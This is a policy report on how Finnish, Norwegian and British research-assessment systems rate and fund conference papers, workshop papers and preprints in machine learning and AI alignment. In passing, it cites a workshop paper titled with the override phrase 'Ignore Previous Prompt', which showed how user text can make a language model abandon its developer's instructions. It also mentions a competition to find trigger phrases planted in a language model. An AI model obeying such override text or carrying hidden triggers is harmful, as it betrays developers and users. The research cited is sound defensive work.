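# How national research-assessment systems credit conference-based AI safety work

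## How research assessment works and what alignment researchers publish

In research assessment, a state or a funder judges the research of universities, often to divide money among them. Assessors call any piece of research they count or grade an "output", whether it is a paper, a dataset, software or something else. The United Kingdom began tying university money to such judgments in 1986, and most European countries have since built their own systems, according to a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI, 2025) defines a national assessment system as a set of procedures that evaluate past work. This excludes grant competitions, which judge proposals, so an academic can do well in one and badly in the other.

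AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make systems pursue what people intend. Much of this research comes out of machine learning, where researchers publish at conferences. Some of it appears less formally, as workshop papers, competition entries, or unreviewed manuscripts posted online. Countries differ greatly in how they credit such work, so an academic who wants to study alignment may have to consider how it will be assessed.

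### Three designs

According to the European Commission, European states after the Second World War generally paid each university a single lump sum, called a block grant. Performance-based funding makes part of the money depend on results. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, says states do this to give universities an incentive to improve and to concentrate money in those that perform best.

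One design is a formula that counts papers. Panels of academics give journals, conferences and publishers a venue rating, and each paper earns the number of points attached to its venue's rating. Suppose an ordinary venue earns one point and a top venue three (these weights are invented). A university with 200 ordinary papers and 100 top ones has 500 points. If all universities together have 10,000, it gets 5 per cent of the funding. Nobody has to read the papers, which keeps the exercise cheap, and an author can look up a paper's value before submitting it. However, a paper in an unlisted venue earns nothing, no matter how good it is.

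In peer-review assessment, universities submit a selection of outputs every few years, and panels of academics grade each one on its merits rather than by its venue's place on a list. In principle, an unreviewed manuscript can score higher than a journal article. But managers often choose what to submit, so their guesses about what the panel will favour also matter. Some countries combine the designs and give their panels citation counts or similar figures to consider alongside the work.

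In other countries, such as the United States, the state runs no such scheme, and hiring and promotion committees apply their discipline's own standards. Those standards can still include a list of venues. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, keeps a list of thirty "top tier" conferences and journals without state backing. It includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three conferences that matter most in what follows, but no workshops.

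These designs leave out two variants that RoRI treats separately: peer review that aims at improvement and does not affect funding, and national evaluation of individual researchers. The second bypasses the university, while in the other designs credit reaches individual researchers only indirectly.

### From the state to the individual

A national formula or panel determines how much money a university receives. The university divides the money among its faculties and departments, using either the national rule or its own. Each department then decides whom to hire and promote, and how much each person teaches. At each step, someone can apply the national rule unchanged, apply it more strictly, or ignore it.

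National assessment incentives can shape local practice even when little money is attached to them. Norway's publication indicator moved only marginal sums, and the government put little pressure on universities to copy it internally. Yet Aagaard (2015), in *How incentives trickle down*, often found local practice following the national incentives quite closely, though with large variation between institutions, fields and departments. According to a European Commission summary, performance-based systems have visible effects whether they govern a small or a large share of university funding.

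*The missing link*, a study of two Danish universities, concluded that local managers to some extent determine whether a national system is strong or weak. How they used Denmark's publication indicator depended on the money at stake, what they thought their university's problem was, which rival indicators people already used, and the institution's culture. The amount of money at stake is therefore a poor guide to the pressure on any one academic. Judging that pressure requires information about the department, which most national documents don't provide.

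Before the 2021 round of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's periodic peer-review assessment of research, Times Higher Education reported a survey in which 17.5 per cent of respondents said their department had told them to expect a change of role if they fell short of the standard managers wanted. 10.3 per cent said they had been told to expect a change of contract. Both figures count reported warnings, which are weaker evidence of the assessment's effect on careers than actual demotions would be.

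The contract matters because it sets teaching hours. Times Higher Education found in official figures that several universities reported a jump in the share of staff on teaching-only contracts in the run-up to the same REF, and that at two of them more than two-thirds of full-time staff appeared to have moved to such contracts in a single year. One British academic, writing in ISRF's *The Two-Tier University*, puts the teaching load on these contracts at roughly twice that of a teaching-and-research post. This is one person's account of one university, but if it is close to typical, a poor research record can leave an academic without time for research on any topic.

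### Why computer science publishes in conferences

In most disciplines, researchers present work at conferences and later publish it in journals. Computer scientists often treat the conference paper as the publication itself. In a 2009 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued that this happened because the field grew up in the jet age, moved quickly and had no long publishing tradition. Conferences could review a paper, print it and bring its readers together within months.

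University committees were used to journals and did not always give conference papers due credit. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, the main North American body for the field, issued a memo to correct them. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* warned against treating journal papers as the only proof of achievement. It claimed that a conference paper reached print in seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal paper, and got four or five reviews rather than two or three.

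Fortnow accepted the history but argued that by 2009 the main job of a conference had become rating papers and people, and that hiring committees looked first at the number and quality of a candidate's conferences. He said program committees decided hard cases by consensus, which favoured safe, incremental papers over ones that opened new directions. If he was right, the problem would affect any young subject, whatever the state's rules. He wanted the field to move to journals, but it mostly has not. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, also written for the Computing Research Association, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) still call peer-reviewed conferences the primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals", with acceptance rates that can fall below 20 per cent.

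The same group's longer guide, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), is more careful about what a venue proves. It treats a venue's standing as a useful but not definitive sign of a paper's worth, since weak papers get into good venues and good papers into weak ones. It also notes that some subfields now run journal-style review ahead of their conferences, and lists more consistent recognition by funding bodies as one benefit.

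### How a paper gets through NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR

The three leading general conferences in machine learning are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three are annual, with staggered deadlines. Papers for ICML 2026 were due in January for a meeting in July. NeurIPS set its 2026 deadline for 6 May and its decisions for 24 September. ICLR set its next deadline for full papers for 25 September, the day after the NeurIPS decisions, with abstracts due the week before.

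Authors upload an anonymous paper of eight or nine pages, plus appendices, to the website OpenReview. Reviewers who do not know the authors' names write reports, and the authors reply. A more senior academic, the area chair, then weighs the reports and replies and recommends a decision. ICLR shows its reviews to the public during the discussion and lets authors revise the paper, while NeurIPS allows only a written reply.

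An accepted paper goes into the proceedings, the published collection of the conference's papers. ICML's appear in a series called *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Inclusion in the proceedings makes a paper archival, meaning formally published, and is the step that counts in most venue ratings. NeurIPS reserves the right in its 2026 handbook to revoke a paper's accepted status if nobody presents it in person, so researchers may have to pay for travel to get credit. ICML dropped the equivalent requirement in 2026 and now treats papers in its proceedings alike whether or not the authors attend, though one author must still buy a virtual registration.

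NeurIPS does not count a rejected paper as a publication. ICLR's author guidelines treat rejected papers as non-archival, and authors may submit them elsewhere, although the original submissions and their reviews stay online. All three conferences also accept work that has already appeared on a preprint server or at a workshop without proceedings. One project can therefore exist as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, and an assessment scheme that counts publications may include only one of them.

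### Five kinds of output

A full conference paper has passed the review just described and appears in the proceedings. One example from alignment is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2017. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the program on the answers.

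Workshops are small meetings, usually a day long, that run alongside a conference under their own organisers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals for this year's meeting, and the Brazilian computing laboratory LNCC's *ICLR 2026 Workshops Open Opportunities for Paper Submissions* lists AI alignment and safety among the themes of that conference's 40 workshops. Workshop papers come in two kinds, and the difference matters more for credit than for science.

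An archival workshop paper appears in published proceedings. Many organisers use CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series. AIIDE, a conference on AI in games and entertainment, offers it to its workshops. In AI safety, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues published *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* in the series in 2019, after a safety workshop at the AAAI conference. The author gets a citable publication, but the big conferences refuse later papers that substantially repeat it.

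Non-archival workshop papers can still be published elsewhere later. Under the rules in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and stay out of the proceedings. The guidance describes workshops as informal venues for work in progress. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Perez and Ribeiro, is an example from a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety. It showed how a user's text could make a language model stop following its developer's instructions.

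A competition entry is a solution to a task that organisers set and score. NeurIPS holds its competitions on the same days as its workshops. In one task of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams had to find hidden trigger phrases that the organisers had planted in a language model. Each team submitted a set of phrases. Any paper about the method is a separate output, which the team has to write and find a venue for.

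The last type of publication is the preprint, a paper that researchers make public, usually on the server arXiv, before peer review or without it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues posted in 2016, helped set the field's agenda as a preprint. The Computing Research Association acknowledges in its guide that a preprint can get more citations and downloads than its peer-reviewed version, which is awkward for any scheme that counts only the latter.

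### The claim under test

Some people worry that assessment rules keep academics away from alignment work. For this to happen, alignment work must earn less credit than other work the same academic could do, the shortfall must affect the academic's hiring, promotion or teaching hours, and the academic must choose another subject as a result. Each of these conditions can fail on its own.

Whether alignment work earns less credit depends on what it is compared with. A machine-learning lecturer who leaves alignment for computer vision would still submit to much the same conferences, so a low rating for NeurIPS hurts both subjects equally. Alignment earns less credit than computer vision only if a larger share of it ends up in workshops, competitions and preprints, or if conferences reject it more often. For a philosopher or an economist, the alternative is a journal article, so a low conference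 rating could directly put alignment work at a disadvantage. Testing for these effects requires both the ratings and counts of where alignment papers appear.

Showing whether a university's assessment incentives reach individual academics requires evidence from inside departments: promotion criteria, workload rules, and academics' reports of what their managers tell them. National rules can't show this because local practice varies widely, as Aagaard found.

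The effect of assessment on what academics study is the hardest to establish, because an academic under pressure can more easily send the same alignment research to a better-rated venue. Evidence that ratings change where people publish therefore does not show that they also change the subjects people choose. The British survey comes closer, since 15.4 per cent of its respondents said they had received requests to change the focus of their research to suit the REF. But the figure covers academics in general and does not show how many of them made the change. The OECD's *New expectations and demands from science* argues that narrow performance measures create perverse incentives and undervalue work such as support for policy making. That makes an effect on choice of subject plausible, but the paper does not test for one.

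There would be strong evidence that assessment affects alignment research if a country changed a conference's rating and the amount of alignment research then shifted among academics whose jobs depend on the rating, but not among comparable colleagues whose jobs do not. Failing that, academics could be asked what limits their alignment work, ideally without mentioning assessment, since grants, computing power and industry salaries could also explain how much they do. The effect may also differ by career stage, because a lecturer on probation has reason to care about points that a tenured professor can ignore.

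## Finland's conference ratings and the money attached to them

Finland is probably the easiest country in which to put a price on a conference paper. The Ministry of Education and Culture divides most of the universities' core funding by formula, and part of that formula counts publications, weighted by public venue ratings. The ratings come from the Publication Forum (Julkaisufoorumi, or JUFO). About 300 researchers from universities and research institutes sit on its panels, each of which covers a group of disciplines (Julkaisufoorumi, 2026). They grade journals, book publishers and some conferences as level 1 (basic), level 2 (leading) or level 3 (highest). Until the end of 2025, venues that did not qualify for level 1 were rated level 0. They are now called "other identified publication channels", though the ministry's weights still have a column for level 0.

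The share of core funding based on publications has grown. Two unions of Finnish academics, Tieteentekijät and Professoriliitto (2020), put it at under 1 per cent in 2006 and 13 per cent from 2015, when the ministry began to weight publications by JUFO level. The share is now 14 per cent.

### How a conference paper gets its level

In the ministry's data collection, a peer-reviewed paper in conference proceedings is type A4. The rules for rating one are in the Publication Forum's *Decision on level of individual publications* (2025). The paper must have a registered ISSN, the number that identifies a series, or an ISBN, the number that identifies a book. This excludes papers from workshops without proceedings, and a university can report a preprint only alongside a published article or book that qualifies. VIRTA, the national publication database, then uses the number and the conference's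 name to assign a level automatically:

1. If the Publication Forum has rated the conference under its own name, the paper takes that level.
2. If not, the paper takes the level of the series in which the proceedings appear.
3. If there is no series, or the series has no rating, the paper takes the publisher's level.

NeurIPS and ICLR have their own ratings, so the first step determines the level of their papers. MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, has no rating of its own, so its papers take level 1 from the series they appear in, Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing, had neither its own rating nor a rated series when researchers requested a rating for it, so its papers took level 1 from their publisher, the Association for Computational Linguistics.

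Far more conferences used to have their own ratings. According to the University of Turku's 2019 library page *Confused about the Publication Forum's Ratings for Conference Publications?*, the Forum decided in June 2016 to rate a conference under its own name only if its level differed substantially from that of its series or publisher, and removed more than 3,000 conference ratings. By November 2025, 141 conferences had their own rating.

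A very selective conference can therefore earn the same as the weakest one in its series until somebody argues for a higher level. Researchers can do this through an online portal, where they propose a level and give their reasons. Turku's librarians also warn that level 1 is so broad that quality varies widely within it, and that their own database sometimes lists the wrong level for a conference.

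The level that counts is the one in force in the year of publication. A later promotion does nothing for older papers.

### What a level is worth in euros

From 2025 to 2028, a peer-reviewed article or conference paper earns 0.1 points at level 0, 1 at level 1, 3 at level 2 and 4 at level 3. The ministry multiplies the points by 1.2 if the paper is openly available. NeurIPS was at level 3 in 2025, so an open NeurIPS paper from that year earns 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 points. ICLR was at level 1, so an open ICLR paper earns 1.2.

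Finland gives conference papers and journal articles the same coefficients, which removes a disadvantage that a philosopher or an economist working on alignment might expect. A scholarly monograph earns four times as many points as an article at the same level, so a philosopher's book on alignment from a level 2 publisher earns 12 points, the same as three NeurIPS papers (before any bonus for openness).

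Under a Finnish government decree (Valtioneuvosto, 2024), 81 per cent of universities' core funding depends on performance, with 44 per cent of the total based on education and 37 per cent on research. According to *On the funding of Finnish universities*, by Kaarle Hämeri (2025), chancellor of the University of Helsinki, the research part consists of 14 per cent of core funding each for publications and research grants, and 9 per cent for doctoral degrees. Core funding came to €1,962 million in 2025, so the universities shared about €275 million on the basis of their publications.

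Heikki Koskinen, a research-support adviser at the same university, reports in *JUFO-luokitus, vastuullinen arviointi ja rahoitusmallit* (2025) that, at 2025 rates, an open article brought in €4,549 at level 1 and €18,197 at level 3. These articles earn 1.2 and 4.8 points respectively, so each point was worth about €3,791. At that rate, €275 million pays for roughly 72,500 points nationally. This total is an estimate based on Koskinen's figures, not an official count.

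| Open-access conference paper from 2025 | Level | Points | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS or ICML | 3 | 4.8 | €18,197 |
| AISTATS (AI and statistics) | 2 | 3.6 | €13,648 |
| ICLR | 1 | 1.2 | €4,549 |
| Peer-reviewed proceedings below level 1 | 0 | 0.12 | €455 |

The ministry averages output over three years and pays with a delay, so funding for 2026 depends on what universities published from 2022 to 2024. A paper from 2025 counts towards funding in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If Koskinen's prices are based on average annual points, as the size of the national total suggests, the NeurIPS paper brings in about €6,066 in each of those years. The funding model for 2029 is not yet settled.

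The total the ministry pays for points is also fixed, so if Finnish universities together produced another 1,000 points a year, the value of a point would fall from €3,791 to about €3,740. Koskinen calls this a zero-sum game, in which one university's gain is always a loss to the others. The euro values above therefore hold only for small changes. One more NeurIPS paper would bring Helsinki about €18,000, but if every university doubled its number of NeurIPS papers, the gains would partly cancel out.

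In 2025 and 2026, a brake also stops a university's funding from falling by more than 3 per cent. Helsinki received €7.2 million more in 2025 than the formula alone would have given it. While the brake is holding up a university's funding, an extra paper may add nothing to it. This will not affect papers from 2025 if the brake ends after 2026, as the ministry planned.

Universities' funding can change substantially when many venues change level at once. Hämeri reports that Helsinki gained "several millions" when the classification changed between the 2024 and 2025 distributions, a noticeable amount even for a university with about €455 million in core funding. Hämeri also says that a single article could be at level 2 in 2024 and level 3 in 2025. This seems to conflict with the Publication Forum's rule that an article keeps the level of its publication year. Either the remark is imprecise,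 or the ministry applied new levels to some older papers.

### How ICLR stayed at level 1

Until 2023, no machine-learning conference was rated level 3. The computing panel surveyed researchers on whether any conferences belonged at that level and, if so, which. The Publication Forum's *13 conferences accepted to JUFO level 3* (2023) lists those promoted, including NeurIPS, ICML, and conferences on computer vision, security, databases and other subjects. The steering group, which has the final say over the panels' proposals, approved the list in May 2023, and the new levels applied to papers published from the start of that year.

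ICLR stayed at level 1. The panel had discussed ten more conferences for level 3, and the steering group allowed it to return to them in the autumn. In November 2023, however, the panel postponed all further proposals for levels 2 and 3 until the next full re-evaluation, in 2026. To keep the ratings predictable, the Publication Forum reviews level 2 only every four years and allows panels only minor corrections in between.

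Between 2023 and the spring of 2026, researchers submitted seven proposals to raise ICLR's rating, five to level 2 and two to level 3. The texts are in the minutes of the Publication Forum's computing panel, *Panel meeting (2) 19.5.2026* (2026). One submitter calls the rating "a huge injustice" and an embarrassing error. Most argue that people in machine learning regard NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as equals. One adds that each of the three accepts only about 25 to 30 per cent of submissions, and that their papers run to about ten pages, which brings them close to journal articles.

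The longest proposal relies on citations, giving ICLR an h5-index of 362, compared with 371 for NeurIPS and 272 for ICML. An h5-index of 362 means that 362 of a venue's papers from the past five years have at least 362 citations each. The measure favours large conferences because they have more papers that might become highly cited, so it cannot show that a typical ICLR paper is better than a typical ICML one. It does make a gap of two levels between them hard to defend. The same proposal cites ICLR's top grade in the Australian CORE ranking. Two others cite CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences, but this shows little more than that another list includes ICLR.

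The panel's ratings are harder to defend when ICLR is compared with lower-ranked conferences. According to one proposer, machine-learning researchers treat AAAI and AISTATS as second-tier venues, for papers that did not get into the big three, yet both were rated level 2. If NeurIPS rejects a Finnish group's paper, the group can try ICLR, whose deadline comes soon afterwards, for 1.2 points, or AISTATS for 3.6. AISTATS would bring the university about €9,100 more, although it is the less prestigious choice by the proposer's account.

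Whether this puts alignment at a disadvantage is less clear. Computer vision's leading conferences were all rated above level 1, with ICCV at level 3 and CVPR and ECCV at level 2. Alignment researchers had two leading conferences at level 3 and one at level 1. The low rating also affected other machine-learning subjects, and authors could avoid the loss by choosing another conference.

### What the computing panel decided in 2026

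On 19 May 2026 the panel proposed level 2 for ICLR. The number of conferences it can place at that level is limited. For journals and series, level 2 may hold at most a quarter of the papers published in all the series on a panel's list. Conferences do not fit this rule well, because many conferences with their own rating have no ISSN, and the database the Forum used for publication volumes leaves out venues without one. The steering group therefore took conferences out of the calculation and capped their number instead, according to minutes from 27 November (Julkaisufoorumi, 2025). A panel may put as many conferences at level 2 as it previously had at levels 2 and 3 together, which is 66 for computing.

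Because the number of level 2 places is capped, conferences must compete for promotion, however good they are. In its tables, the panel promotes ICLR, EMNLP and three other conferences, on computational biology, interactive design and augmented reality, to level 2, but names none that would leave it. If all 66 places were full, the panel had to make room for these five before the list became final.

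EMNLP's promotion matters for research on language models. ACL, the other main conference in the field, was already at level 3, so before the change an open ACL paper earned four times as much as an open EMNLP paper. NAACL, ACL's North American sister conference, stayed at level 1. The proposals for EMNLP and NAACL were worded identically and both relied on CSRankings, so the panel must have had other grounds for rating them differently, but the minutes don't record any. ECAI, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, also stayed at level 1. Its proposer pointed out that it had run since the 1970s and wondered whether it had dropped off the list because of a technical error.

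These decisions were preliminary. The panels published their proposals in June, took comments until 31 August, and settled their final versions in the autumn. The steering group scheduled confirmation for 7 December 2026. At the start of December, ICLR's level 2 was still a proposal, but a reversal is unlikely because seven submissions supported it and the panel agreed with them. The new levels take effect on 1 January 2027.

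### Why level 3 is ending

By then NeurIPS and ICML will have lost their level 3 rating, because the steering group has abolished that level. JUFO originally had only levels 1 and 2. According to the physics panel's minutes, *Panel meeting (3) 20.11.2025* (Publication Forum, 2025), the quotas in 2011 counted journal titles, and some fields found level 2 too broad, so the Forum added a level above it. From 2014 the quotas counted papers instead. That made both upper levels more exclusive, and many panels ended up with level 3 lists that the minutes call "unhappy compromises".

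Panel members and other users of the ratings told the Publication Forum in surveys that the distinction between levels 2 and 3 was the least important and least credible. Level 3 alone also treated disciplines more unequally than levels 2 and 3 combined. The Forum wanted to ease the pressure on researchers to aim for a handful of venues and to make it harder to misuse the levels to judge individuals.

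Most panels welcomed or accepted the change. The mathematics panel protested unanimously that a finer scale was needed to recognise real differences in quality. It feared that if a single top level covered a quarter of all publications, universities would conclude that aiming any higher was "no longer relevant for institutional funding or recognition". The ICLR case weakens this argument. A finer scale recognises more differences, but it also gives a panel more room for error and increases the effect of each error on funding. If the present coefficients are kept, the most that a misjudgement can change the weight of a conference paper will fall from a factor of four to a factor of three.

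The Forum timed the reform so that it would not disturb funding for 2025–2028. The ministry will calculate the funding for 2028 from papers published between 2024 and 2026, all of which have the old levels. ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026 keep level 1. Papers from 2027, the first that could have level 2, do not enter the average until the funding for 2029, so ICLR's promotion will not earn Finnish universities any money under the current model.

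How much funding a conference paper will earn from 2029 is undecided. In minutes from 13 February 2026, Julkaisufoorumi (2026) sets out two options for the funding model that starts that year. One keeps publications in the formula, using the 2027 levels, and their share could stay at 14 per cent, rise or fall. It would also add a bonus for papers with an open preprint version, which would benefit machine-learning authors because they routinely post preprints. From 2033, however, the open-access bonus would go to "diamond" journals, which charge neither readers nor authors, and conference papers might lose it.

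The other option is to remove publications from the formula, as Norway and Denmark have done. The ministry could still consider publishing when it negotiates each university's strategic funding, and JUFO would remain a source of information. Supporters of this option could argue that it would give universities more freedom to decide what good publishing looks like in their fields.

The steering group backed the first option. It argued that a formula is predictable and transparent, and that dropping publications would suggest they were not essential to a university's work and remove universities' reason to keep the national database complete. These are serious points, though they come from the body that oversees the ratings. In June the group added that the Forum should stay open and take more account of responsible assessment. The ministry, which will make the decision, was expected to start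 its own working group in early autumn 2026.

### The ban on judging individuals

JUFO levels are averages over whole venues, and the Publication Forum meant them for the large numbers of papers that a university produces. According to the Turku librarians' summary of the user guide as it stood in 2019, the levels are not intended for judging individual publications or researchers. The Forum has since turned this advice into a prohibition. In the wording that Koskinen quotes, nobody should use the levels to evaluate, compare, recruit or reward individual researchers, and employers and funders must also forbid their reviewers to consider the levels.

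Yet in arguing to abolish level 3, the Forum itself assumes that people use JUFO ratings to assess individual researchers. The physics panel's minutes describe level 3 as playing an important role in this misuse, and mention researchers' anxiety about producing level 3 papers. Koskinen likewise says that the levels are now used, against their purpose, to judge and compare both units and researchers, and that universities themselves encourage staff to publish at the higher levels. Both sources are well placed to know, but neither says how many hiring or promotion committees use the levels this way, or whether computer science departments are among them.

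The evidence about departments is firmer. Linna (2024), in *Opetus- ja kulttuuriministeriön asetus yliopistojen perusrahoituksen laskentakriteereistä*, a draft memo for the ministry, states that universities may spend their core funding as they like. But the memo cites an international evaluation which found that the national funding model strongly influences decisions that are formally the universities' own. The professors' union, Professoriliitto (2023), compared universities' internal funding models and identified five universities, of the thirteen the memo lists, as "faithful followers" of the ministry's model. These five divide most of their money among units by results, measured largely with the ministry's indicators. At Jyväskylä and Eastern Finland, the share that depends on results varies by faculty, and Vaasa does not apply the ministry's model directly.

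A Finnish head of department may well have a budget that rises with JUFO points and instructions to ignore those points when hiring. Koskinen thinks this is incoherent, because nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do ("ought implies can"). Since the funding model forces universities to pay attention to the levels, Koskinen reasons, ethical guidance cannot fairly require them to behave as if the levels did not exist. Koskinen therefore blames the system rather than the people working under it.

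"Forces" seems too strong. A department can take the income from its papers and still hire by reading them, at the risk of losing some money. The difference between one NeurIPS paper and one ICLR paper was €13,648, paid over three years, which is far less than a lecturer costs in a single year. For a researcher who leads five such papers every year, the difference is about €68,000 a year, enough to pay for a post. Few people publish at that rate, and the money goes to the university before any of it reaches the department. Still, a head of department with a tight budget could reasonably consider the difference.

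Once level 3 ends, a committee that ignores the ban will lose the sharpest distinction it could draw, but only for new papers. The steering group first intended to delete level 3 from the historical records too, but in November 2025 it decided to keep each venue's yearly history and the level stored with each paper. The committee will still be able to look up a candidate's work from 2023 to 2026 and find the NeurIPS papers at level 3 and the ICLR papers at level 1.

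## Norway's register of publication channels after it lost its link to university funding

Norway has already done what the Finnish ministry is considering. In 2025 it removed publications from its university funding formula but continued to rate journals and series in the Norwegian Register for Scientific Journals, Series and Publishers, which dates from 2004. A Norwegian academic's paper therefore still has a level and earns points, and each university decides how to use the points.

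### How a venue gets into the register

The Norwegian Directorate for Higher Education and Skills (HK-dir) runs the register. Researchers in Norway, Sweden or Denmark suggest a journal, series or publisher, and HK-dir checks it against a list of criteria. The National Board of Scholarly Publishing, whose members come from universities, research institutes and hospitals, then formally approves or rejects it. According to HK-dir's *About the Norwegian Register*, the board makes these decisions in meetings but discusses only the difficult cases.

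HK-dir's *Criteria for level 1* requires a journal or series to have an ISSN, an academic editorial board of at least three people, and a clear description of its peer review. The review must assess originality and take place before publication, with at least one reviewer independent of both author and publisher. No more than two thirds of the authors from the past two years may come from one institution. Venues that meet these criteria are placed at level 1, and the rest at level 0, where papers earn no points.

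The rule on prior review excludes preprints. Sikt, the state agency that collects the data, also excludes papers that organisers distribute only at the conference, under its reporting rules for publications from 2025 (*Rapportering av vitenskapelig publisering i helsesektoren, instituttsektoren og UH-sektoren*).

The most important rule for machine learning is that a conference cannot enter the register under its own name, whereas Finland rates NeurIPS by name. In Norway, a conference paper takes the level of the series in which the proceedings appear or, if the series has no ISSN, the level of the publisher. Papers do not count if their conference has no series and publishes through whichever university hosts it that year.

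### Who decides what is level 2

Level 2 is for venues with higher international prestige. Seventy panels of academics, each responsible for one field, nominate venues for it, and the National Board accepts or rejects the nominations. Level 2 venues should publish about 20 per cent of the papers in each field. Because the limit applies to the number of papers rather than the number of venues, one large series can take up much of a field's 20 per cent.

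The panels use a website that shows each journal's average citations and its level in Finland and Denmark. Before submitting a change, a panel can simulate its effect on the 20 per cent. Any researcher can leave a public comment arguing for a different level, and the panel must consider these comments before making nominations.

A promotion to level 2 or a demotion from it agreed in 2024 applies only from 2026, according to HK-dir's *Levels and changes in levels*. Authors therefore know a venue's level well before they submit, but the ratings lag behind fast-moving fields such as machine learning. Finland, by contrast, backdated NeurIPS's promotion in 2023.

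### How publication points work

Each publication has a weight that depends on its form and its level:

| Form of publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monograph | 5 | 8 |
| Article in a journal or series (ISSN) | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an anthology (ISBN only) | 0.7 | 1 |

If all the authors work at one institution, it receives the full weight. Otherwise the calculation uses author shares. An author share is one pairing of an author with an institution, so an author with two affiliations creates two shares. Each institution's points are:

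weight × √(the institution's author shares ÷ all author shares) × 1.3 if the paper also has a foreign institution

The square root corrects a bias towards fields whose papers have few authors, which researchers at Aarhus University found when they evaluated the system in 2013. Until 2015, institutions multiplied the weight by the plain fraction, so an institution with one share in ten got a tenth of the weight. It now gets 0.32 of it, which helps subjects like machine learning, where long author lists are common. The National Board also considered it an advantage that the new method made points harder to use on individuals.

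For example, a conference paper might have four authors, three at a Norwegian research institute and one at a Norwegian university. The institute's fraction is then 3/4, with a square root of 0.87, and the university's is 1/4, with a square root of 0.5. The last column shows what the institute would get if the fourth author worked at a foreign university instead.

| How the proceedings count | Institute | University | Institute, with a foreign partner |
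|---|---|---|---|
| Series, level 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Series, level 2 | 2.60 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Anthology, level 1 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Anthology, level 2 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.13 |

At level 1, a paper in an anthology earns 30 per cent less than the same paper in a series. At level 2, it earns two thirds less, which is the same as a paper in a level 1 series. The difference depends on whether the conference's publisher has registered an ISSN, not on the quality of the paper. Finland's formula does not distinguish between anthologies and series. In Norway, a philosopher choosing between a journal and a conference would have to check both the conference's level and whether its proceedings have an ISSN.

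### ICCV at level 1

A conference's level in the register can be far from its standing. HK-dir's *IEEE International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV)* lists ICCV, which Finland had at level 3, at level 1 in every year from 2006 to 2024. HK-dir's *International Conference on Computing Networking and Communications (ICNC)* lists ICNC at the same level in 2023 and 2024. A commenter on the ICCV entry pointed to the conference's very high h5-index and wrote that it "should certainly be a level 2 publication".

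The low rating has lost Norwegian universities very few points because they publish so little at ICCV. When co-authored papers are divided up, their output there came to about 1.3 papers in 2021 and a sixth of a paper in 2019, with none in any other year from 2006 to 2022. The 2021 papers earned 2.04 points and would have earned 6.12 at level 2, so the whole sector lost about four points. This may also be why ICCV has kept its low rating, since few people in Norway have had a reason to argue for a higher one.

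ICML papers appear in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), a series with one ISSN that also publishes workshop proceedings. The register rates the series as a whole, so ICML papers and workshop papers in PMLR must have the same level. A panel that wanted to raise ICML's level would also have to triple the points for the workshop papers and fit the entire series into its 20 per cent quota. ICML could therefore be rated below its international standing even if the whole panel thought highly of it.

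The same rule benefits small meetings. The Northern Lights Deep Learning Workshop (2020), for example, had its proceedings approved at level 1. For an alignment researcher, an archival workshop paper in an approved series can count as much as a paper at a selective conference. NeurIPS and ICLR do not publish in PMLR, so their levels depend on their own proceedings and cannot be inferred from the ratings of ICCV or ICML.

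### Who still gets paid

Publications first affected Norwegian university budgets in 2006. The government had wanted research money to depend less on student numbers. It considered a body that would rank each department's research, as in Britain, but thought this too bureaucratic, according to *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024), a report by the National Board (Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget).

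HK-dir's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) announced that publications would stop counting toward university funding from 2025. Because the ministry had always used figures from two years earlier, universities got nothing for their publications from 2023, although academics had written them while points still brought in money. At the same time, the government removed the formula's other research indicators, which covered grants and doctorates.

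Universities still have to report their publications, because the government values the statistics. HK-dir still approves new venues and assessed 394 for its *Decision meeting 23. January 2026*.

Publication points still affect the basic grant that research institutes receive from the state. These institutes, such as the technology institute SINTEF, are outside the universities and get most of their income from commissioned research. Publications determine 33 per cent of the performance-based part of the grant, income from Norwegian clients 43 per cent, international income 20 per cent, and doctorates and patents the rest. The institutes compete within four groups, so technology institutes do not compete with social science ones.

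Hospitals also receive funding for their publications. The 2024 budget proposal gave the regional health authorities 646 million kroner in results-based research funding, 85 per cent of which depended on a measure that combines publications, doctorates and outside grants.

Whether a paper brings in funding now depends on who employs its authors. In the example above, the institute's 0.87 points count towards its grant, while the university's 0.50 points bring it no money. In 2022, 49 per cent of the institutes' publications also had an author at a university or college. Even at an institute, the incentive may be weaker for individual researchers. SINTEF uses the state's indicators to divide its grant among its institutes, but told the National Board that it does not use publication points to divide the money further.

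This weakens one part of the argument that research assessment keeps academics away from alignment. The Norwegian funding formula no longer gives a university any financial reason to prefer a full conference paper to a non-archival workshop paper or a preprint. If its academics still feel pressure to publish in approved venues, that pressure must come from the university's own rules, hiring committees, grant funders, or habits formed when publications still earned funding.

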